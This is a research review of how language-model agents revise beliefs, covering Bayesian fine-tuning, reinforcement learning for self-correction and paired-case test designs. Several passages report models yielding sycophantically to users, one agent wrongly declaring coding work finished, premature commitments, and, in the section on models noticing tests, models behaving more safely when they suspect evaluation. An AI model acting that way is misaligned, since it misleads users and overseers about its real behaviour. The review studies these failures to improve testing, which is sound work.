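Qiu and colleagues retrained models to update better on new evidence. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, learns which one the user wanted, and tries again with new flights, for five rounds. The assistant can't see the user's preferences for price, duration, departure time and number of stops, which stay the same throughout. Because there are only 624 possible sets of preferences, a simple program can apply Bayes' rule exactly.

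The researchers trained three small models to imitate this program's recommendations, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. For comparison, they trained other copies on the flights the users wanted. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy before training, round 1 to round 5 | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
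| Gemma 2 9B | 37% to 37% | 50% to 61% | 57% to 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% to 38% | 48% to 62% | 57% to 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% to 37% | 43% to 53% | 55% to 68% |
| Bayesian program | 58% to 81% | | |

Training on the program's imperfect guesses worked better than training on the correct answers. This is probably because nobody could work out the correct answer from the evidence in the early rounds, while the program's guess always reflected what the evidence supported at that point.

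The skill carried over to other tasks without further training. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations, and from 54% to 73% on choosing products in a simulated online shop. The method needs a training task simple enough for someone to calculate the right update. Qiu and colleagues did not test it on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

If such training made models too ready to change their minds, noise should mislead them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the trained Gemma. The model agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on correct answers. Agreement didn't change significantly when the evidence was reordered or when one of the user's choices was replaced with a random one, but it fell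 significantly with three random choices. The program saw the same noisy choices, so the result with one random choice shows that Gemma reacted to a little noise roughly as the program did, not that it ignored the noise.

The researchers could also read beliefs about the user's preferences from inside both trained copies, but more accurately from the one trained on Bayesian guesses. Transferring that copy's beliefs into the other improved the other's recommendations, but not to the same level as the Bayesian-trained copy's. This suggests that training on Bayesian guesses improved both the beliefs and how the model used them.

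This is the most direct evidence that training can improve how a model weighs evidence. It doesn't show that the model would look for evidence, because the task supplied a new observation every round. The models also didn't have to abandon a diagnosis they had already acted on.

### Reinforcement learning for revision

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earns rewards more likely. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which trains a model on its own first and second attempts at a problem. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers that the second attempt fixed rose from 9.5% to 14.5%, while the rate at which it changed correct answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The model improved more at leaving correct answers alone, which counting only corrected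 errors would not have shown.

SCoRe needs space for a complete second attempt after the first. In a comparison in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), its rewrites often ran out of space, even on some of the easier problems. The paper proposes a method that keeps the start of the original reasoning and redirects the rest. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to correct individual steps. It found that correction was more reliable when training started with reinforcement learning than when it started with worked examples.

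Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, trained models not to settle on an answer before reasoning through the problem. Their software cuts off a model's reasoning at several points and asks for an immediate answer. It lowers the reward if the model was confident from the start and raises it if confidence grew gradually. On hard arithmetic puzzles, accuracy more than tripled, a gain of 42 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by 6.6 points.

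The penalty can also apply when early confidence is justified, such as on an easy problem. Neither this method nor SCoRe tests whether a model will change a label when new evidence arrives, because all the information is in the question.

In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) study agents that have to ask for evidence. An agent that loses track of what it has learned may ask useless questions until the run fails. Ordinary training then penalises the whole run, including any good questions near the beginning. Their method, T3, ends a training run once the agent stops making progress, so useless questions no longer count against the good ones before them.

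T3 stops a training run when the agent shows signs of lost progress, which depend on the task. If the agent is guessing a hidden number, T3 stops the run as soon as a guess contradicts earlier feedback. If it is identifying hidden circuits, T3 stops the run after three turns that rule out no candidates. T3 raised accuracy on the number task from 61% to 91% with one training algorithm and from 96% to nearly 100% with another. Across five tasks, it also cut the amount of text generated during training by up to 34%.

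Cutting runs short at the wrong time can ruin the training. On the circuit task, ordinary training reached 62% accuracy and T3 reached 78%. Stopping runs at random with a 10% chance per step gave 69%, so some of T3's benefit may come from shorter runs alone. With a 50% chance per step, accuracy fell to 13%. For an agent tracing website failures, developers would need a reliable sign that its queries had stopped narrowing down the cause. Such a sign is much harder to define than a guess that contradicts earlier feedback.

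### Revising without yielding to pressure

The main objection to all this training is that a model taught to change its mind more readily may also give way to a user who is wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured both tendencies. They gave models factual questions with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own, and attributed the suggestion either to the user or to a credible source such as an expert or a textbook. The suggestion was correct for half the questions.

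Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was less willing to change its answer whoever made the suggestion, so it would have missed many corrections even though it resisted the user's suggestions more often.

Instructions not to defer to the user had the same side effect of making models less likely to follow reliable sources. The drops in deference to users and to reliable sources were closely correlated (0.87 for the leading models). The researchers then set 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small models to zero. They chose these weights using only examples of models yielding to a user. The altered models yielded less and kept most of their general ability, but also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources.

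This is good evidence that yielding and useful revision share some mechanisms, at least in small models, but it doesn't prove that training must always change both together. SCoRe increased corrections while reducing how often the model changed correct answers to wrong ones, although no user was pressing it to change. Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, so they can already distinguish strong support from weak to some degree. Training could build on that by rewarding a model for changing its answer when the evidence for doing so is good and keeping it when the evidence is poor.

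Another method, used in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), has the agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. The agent can then compare the message with a record that the user's insistence has not influenced. The record could also strengthen a wrong first label, since Gemma became more confident when it could see its own earlier answer. Recording the evidence next to each claim should reduce that risk, because the agent can check whether the user has supplied a new fact or only repeated an objection.

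## How to test whether an agent revises

If every case in a test starts with a wrong label, an agent can score well by always changing the label. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gave 11 models five instructions for reconsidering their answers to yes-or-no questions. All five lowered accuracy on average, and the instructions that pushed hardest for a switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

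A test in which the right answer always changes can make a model look better at revising than it is. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten models to choose the candidate who had been given priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All ten chose correctly. The researchers then withdrew the priority. The models switched correctly 93.1% of the time when a different candidate had the highest score, but when the original candidate had the highest score and was still the right choice, they kept their answer only 46.7% of the time. Brief written reasoning raised the latter figure to 74.5%.

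Misleading starts can also make a method look more effective than it normally is. Abaskohi and colleagues found that DeepRewind reduced overturned conclusions by 26 points when the agent started from the least plausible belief, compared with about 19 points from an ordinary start.

### A case and its twin

The solution is to build cases in pairs. In an invented pair based on the website failure, both cases open with slow-query warnings in the database log, which make "database fault" a reasonable first label, followed by some ambiguous readings. In the misleading-start case, the payment log then shows that the payment service's certificate has expired, which explains the failure. In the twin, the database is at fault, and the expired certificate belongs to a test server that no customer uses.

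An agent that always switches to "payment fault" is right on every case with a misleading start and wrong on every twin. An agent that never switches has the opposite results, so both average 50%. The two versions of a case have to look alike until the payment log appears, or an agent could learn to tell them apart without weighing the evidence.

The software records the agent's label, what it opened and what it did at each step. The tester can then separate the four failures.

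| Failure | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Bad first label | The label is wrong after the first cue, as expected on a misleading start but not on a twin |
| Failing to seek or notice evidence | The decisive item was available, but the agent never retrieved or opened it |
| Misreading evidence | The agent opened the decisive item and kept the wrong label |
| Acting before the evidence arrives | The agent did something hard to undo before the decisive item was available |

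An agent can open a long log without noticing the important line. The tester can check by showing the line on its own to a copy of the agent and asking what it implies.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, separated several of these stages. Ten models searched small collections of documents about fictional people and events. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna's main problem was finding the evidence. Compared with runs that had no suggestion, its accuracy fell by 43.5 points, and it was 55.5 points less likely to retrieve any document supporting the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved and opened such documents about as often as it did without the suggestion but still lost 15.2 points of accuracy, so its main problem was using the evidence.

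The suggestion came from a user, so deference may explain part of the effect. Luna may also have found less contrary evidence because it typed the suggested name into a keyword search.

A tester who counts only how often agents open contrary evidence can misjudge whether an instruction to look for it improved their accuracy. With that instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points with almost no change in what it opened.

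### Order and delay

The simplest measure of an order effect is the accuracy gap between two orders of the same evidence. A gap near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. In *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), swapping the order of a correct text and a conflicting one had effects ranging from −11.4 to +55.6 points across six combinations of model and task. The tester should therefore also count how many individual answers change, and compare that with how many change between repeated runs in the same order. This comparison matters because agents vary a good deal even when the order stays the same. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two runs of the same task without any planted fault agreed only 63.3% of the time.

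Test results can also depend on whether the agent has to search for the evidence. Xiao and Yu swapped two search results so that the document supporting the wrong answer came first. This made the agent 8 to 66 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer in the nine models with reliable data. When they put all the relevant documents in the prompt, they detected no order effect in nine of the ten models. The two settings differed in other ways, including a limit of three searches or document openings, but an agent that passes when given the evidence may still fail when it has to search.

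The second measure is the number of steps the agent takes to change its label after opening the decisive evidence. Any delay before that should not count, because it is a failure to seek evidence.

Agents seldom state their labels. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that agents prompted to plan their work never explicitly stated a belief and updated it against the evidence. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, researchers replaced one important tool result with a faulty one, then let accurate results resume. The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs, but mostly without mentioning the conflict. A tester therefore has to ask for the label, but asking could itself make the agent reconsider. One way to avoid this is to copy the context at each step, ask the copy, and keep its answer out of the original run. Kumaran and colleagues similarly left Gemma's confidence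 out of its next prompt.

The average delay can also make an agent that rarely revises look good. Suppose one agent changes its label after two steps in 30% of cases and never changes it in the rest, while another changes its label after five steps in 90% of cases. The first has the shorter average delay because cases without a change are left out of the average. The share of labels corrected within, say, ten steps is a better measure.

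A correction may not last. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory gave the wrong room, then the right one, then a wrong one again, although the agent had not moved. The tester should count a changed label as a correction only if it lasts until the end of the run.

### From the label to the action

The number of steps between an agent changing a label and changing its actions shows whether it uses what it has learned. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this. In one example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In cases of this type, Qwen3.5-27B identified the old information as out of date 76% of the time when asked directly, but applied the new information only 39% of the time when a request depended on it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 92% and 71%. *STALE* put each question in a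 separate call, so it measured the gap between identifying outdated information and acting on the change, but not how long an agent takes to close that gap.

The test must include cases in which the correct action differs between the two labels, because an unchanged action isn't always a failure. The agent should carry on if restarting the same server is the right action under both labels, or if the new probability is still above the threshold for acting.

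An agent can also act correctly with the wrong label. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, had seven models experiment on simulated organisms, diagnose a hidden fault and then repair the damage. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty organisms but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A repair could succeed without the correct diagnosis because changing another gene could compensate for the faulty one.

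The same record shows whether the agent acted too soon. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports premature commitments in 11.1% of 540 episodes on a customer-service benchmark. The rate was 19.3% for airline tasks and 0.8% for retail tasks, so it depends largely on the choice of tasks. Language models used as judges approved 9 to 11 of the 11 premature commitments that people had confirmed. Software that checks the order of events in the record is a safer way to score premature commitment.

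### Wrongful revision

The rate of wrongful revision is how often the agent ends with a wrong label on twins it first labeled correctly. A low rate is good only if the agent also corrects wrong labels, since an agent that never changes a label has a rate of zero.

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tested both kinds of response on 800 medical questions. Models that had answered wrongly received valid corrective evidence, and models that had answered correctly faced pressure without evidence. One method corrected 98% of wrong answers but scored only 36% overall because models using it so often abandoned correct answers under pressure. Another corrected 60% and scored 90% overall. If the overall score is the share of questions handled properly, at most about a quarter of the second method's initial answers were wrong, and a larger share would have lowered its score. The tester should report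 the two rates separately so that readers can apply them to their own mix of cases.

Pressure and misleading evidence can both lead an agent to revise wrongly. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, models that reviewed code without the thinking-in-bets method wrongly reversed their judgement after mistaken criticism in 9% to 28% of cases. The twins described here test only misleading evidence, so an agent could do well on them and still yield to an insistent user.

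### A fresh copy without the label

To measure how an agent's earlier classification affects its accuracy, the tester gives a new session of the same model the evidence the agent has seen, with the agent's own conclusions removed. The difference in accuracy between the new session and the original agent is the fresh-copy gap.

Part of that gap may come from the length of the agent's history. Xiao and Yu tested this with searches that had started down a dead end. With no history, Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in every run. It switched in 87% of runs after ten steps of irrelevant history, and in 23.5% after ten steps along the dead end. Length alone accounted for 13 of the 76.5 points lost. A test of labels needs a similar control, in which the agent has a history of the same length but no label.

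Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, compared the same coding agents on tasks started from scratch and on tasks that another agent had wrongly declared finished. On the larger set of tasks, inheriting the unfinished work lowered success by 20.6 to 53.5 points. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the agents passed most of those tests when they started from scratch.

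Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. But repairing someone else's code can be harder than writing new code, and that difficulty also lowers the score. GPT-6 Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of the 30 failed runs the researchers examined. The code also came from a different agent, so the gap doesn't measure how strongly an agent holds to its own conclusions.

### A worked evaluation

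In this invented example, a developer tests an agent on 200 misleading starts and their 200 twins, and gives a fresh copy of the agent the same evidence without the label.

| Cases | Long-running agent | Fresh copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading starts | 116 right (58%) | 162 right (81%) | −23 points |
| Twins | 180 right (90%) | 168 right (84%) | +6 points |
| Average | 74% | 82.5% | −8.5 points |

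The long-running agent failed on 42% of misleading starts, while the fresh copy, which never saw the label, failed on 19%. Early commitment therefore can't explain all of the agent's failures. The label and the history that came with it account for the remaining 23 percentage points.

The agent did better than the fresh copy on the twins, though it had no extra evidence, because the fresh copy also saw the first cue. It probably did better because an agent that holds on to its label is harder to mislead when the label is right. If it started every twin with the right label, its wrongful revision rate was 10%.

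The standard error of the 23-point gap, treating the two sets of runs as separate samples, is

√(0.58 × 0.42/200 + 0.81 × 0.19/200) ≈ 0.045

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 14 to 32 points. The label almost certainly did harm on these cases, but how much is uncertain. The same formula gives an interval from −1 to 13 points for the advantage on the twins, so that advantage may be due to chance.

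Because both systems faced the same cases, the developer can get a narrower interval by counting the cases that only one of them got right. If only the fresh copy was right in 56 misleading starts and only the long-running agent in 10, the interval narrows to between 16 and 30 points. Cases built from the same template widen the interval because they are not independent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* accounted for such clusters and gave an interval of 6.1% to 16.5% for its rate of premature commitments, about twice as wide as the formula for independent episodes would give.

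Whether the developer should hide the label depends on how often first labels are wrong in practice. If a share *w* of them are wrong, hiding the label gains 23*w* percentage points of accuracy and loses 6(1 − *w*). The gain and loss are equal when *w* is about 21%. With 10% wrong first labels, the long-running agent would be right 87% of the time and the fresh copy 84%. With 40%, they would be right 77% and 83% of the time. These calculations treat all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are.

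### When the label decides what the agent sees

When an agent is free to choose what evidence to gather, its early label influences that choice. A fresh copy given the resulting record may therefore see one-sided evidence and reach the same wrong answer. The gap between the two will then look small even though the label did great harm.

The developer can add a fresh copy that reads all the available evidence. Suppose that copy gets 93% of the misleading starts right in the worked example. Then 12 points of the long-running agent's 35-point shortfall come from evidence it never collected, and 23 come from how it used the evidence it had.

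Another approach is to restart the agent from successive points in a failed run and see when it can no longer succeed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) did this for coding agents and located the decisive step in 47 runs. In 35 of them, it came at or before the agent's first edit, usually while the agent was reading something. A tester who starts watching only when the agent changes a file will often miss it. The method can misplace the step because restarts from later points have fewer steps left. When ten runs were given the full allowance of steps at every restart, the decisive step stayed within three places of the original in only six.

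### Evidence that people recognise as decisive

A test of revision is unfair if only its author would find the key evidence decisive. Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault, so they knew which experiments distinguished the true cause from an alternative. Where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one in 91% of sessions, and typically ran 16 more experiments afterwards. They still diagnosed only 30% of those cases correctly.

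Follow-up tests suggest that this apparent refusal to revise arose because the models often couldn't work out what each possible cause implied, though they could recognise a contradiction once someone had spelled it out. When the researchers told the models what each cause predicted, the models used a complete experimental record correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Without those predictions, the figure fell to 51% to 74%.

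Specialists who haven't seen the first label should therefore solve each case and name the item that settled it. The tester can keep only the cases on which they agree. This makes the test easier than real work, where experts often disagree, but when an agent fails, the tester knows that the case could be solved. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), people recovered at least part of the answer in 68.3% of a sample of cases with missing evidence, while the best model did so in 27.8%. The model's failures on the roughly one-third of cases where people recovered nothing are weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

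Specialists should also confirm that the misleading item in each twin is weak. Gogleva and colleagues gave models results that fitted two causes almost equally well. The models recognised these results as uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time. When a model already had a hypothesis, such results led it to revise that hypothesis without good reason in 5 to 13 of 43 cases.

### Models that notice the test

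A model that has seen many tests may look for a planted surprise. If it then changes its label too readily, it will make errors on the twins. But results on the twins won't reveal whether it is checking its evidence more carefully than it would in real use.

*SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks for robots. The models' visible reasoning suggested they suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others. The researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so the tasks that prompted it may also have been easier to handle safely.

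Counting how often models mention being tested probably underestimates the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations can make models behave more safely even when they never mention being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore also measures whether a model can tell test records from records of real use when asked. People testing for revision could build their cases from real incident logs and mix in ordinary cases that contain no surprise.

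### What existing benchmarks cover

Tests of belief revision are older than long-running agents. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models adapt their conclusions to new evidence, and *AGM-Bench* checks models against formal rules of rational revision, including one on preserving earlier beliefs. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracks the probability that a model gives the true answer during a game of Twenty Questions, which can show a change in belief before the label changes. *BeliefShift* (2026) instead tests how well a model tracks changes in the user's beliefs.

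*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that resembles the misleading-start design. Eight models had to name the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. The model changed from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven episodes, and from right to wrong in two.

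The models may have anchored on the first evidence, as Salimi and colleagues conclude, but many may not have known enough to identify the group from any amount of evidence. No model was right in more than 44% of episodes. The researchers did not mark which piece of evidence should have settled each case or give a fresh copy of each model all the evidence at once, so we can't tell from their result whether the models anchored or lacked the knowledge.

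Scores also depend heavily on the task. In *DERELAB* conversations where the correct answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer 43% of the time on one type of reasoning problem but only 5% of the time on another. *ClawArena*, which tests agents as information changes, found that difficulty depended on the design of the updates.

The table compares six recent benchmarks and experiments against the five measures. "Partly" means the researchers measured something related, such as a rate instead of a number of steps.

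| Source | Order gap | Evidence to label | Label to action | Wrongful revision | Fresh-copy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Yu | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Gogleva and colleagues | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Park and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Salimi and colleagues | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Partly |
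| Chao and colleagues | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Park and colleagues' entry for the fresh-copy gap refers to a test where they blocked models from attending to their earlier answer as they began to reply. This raised accuracy by less than one point when the original candidate was still the right choice. Of the six, only theirs is built around pairs of cases where the answer should change in one and stay the same in the other, but their models did not have to search for evidence or act on their answers.
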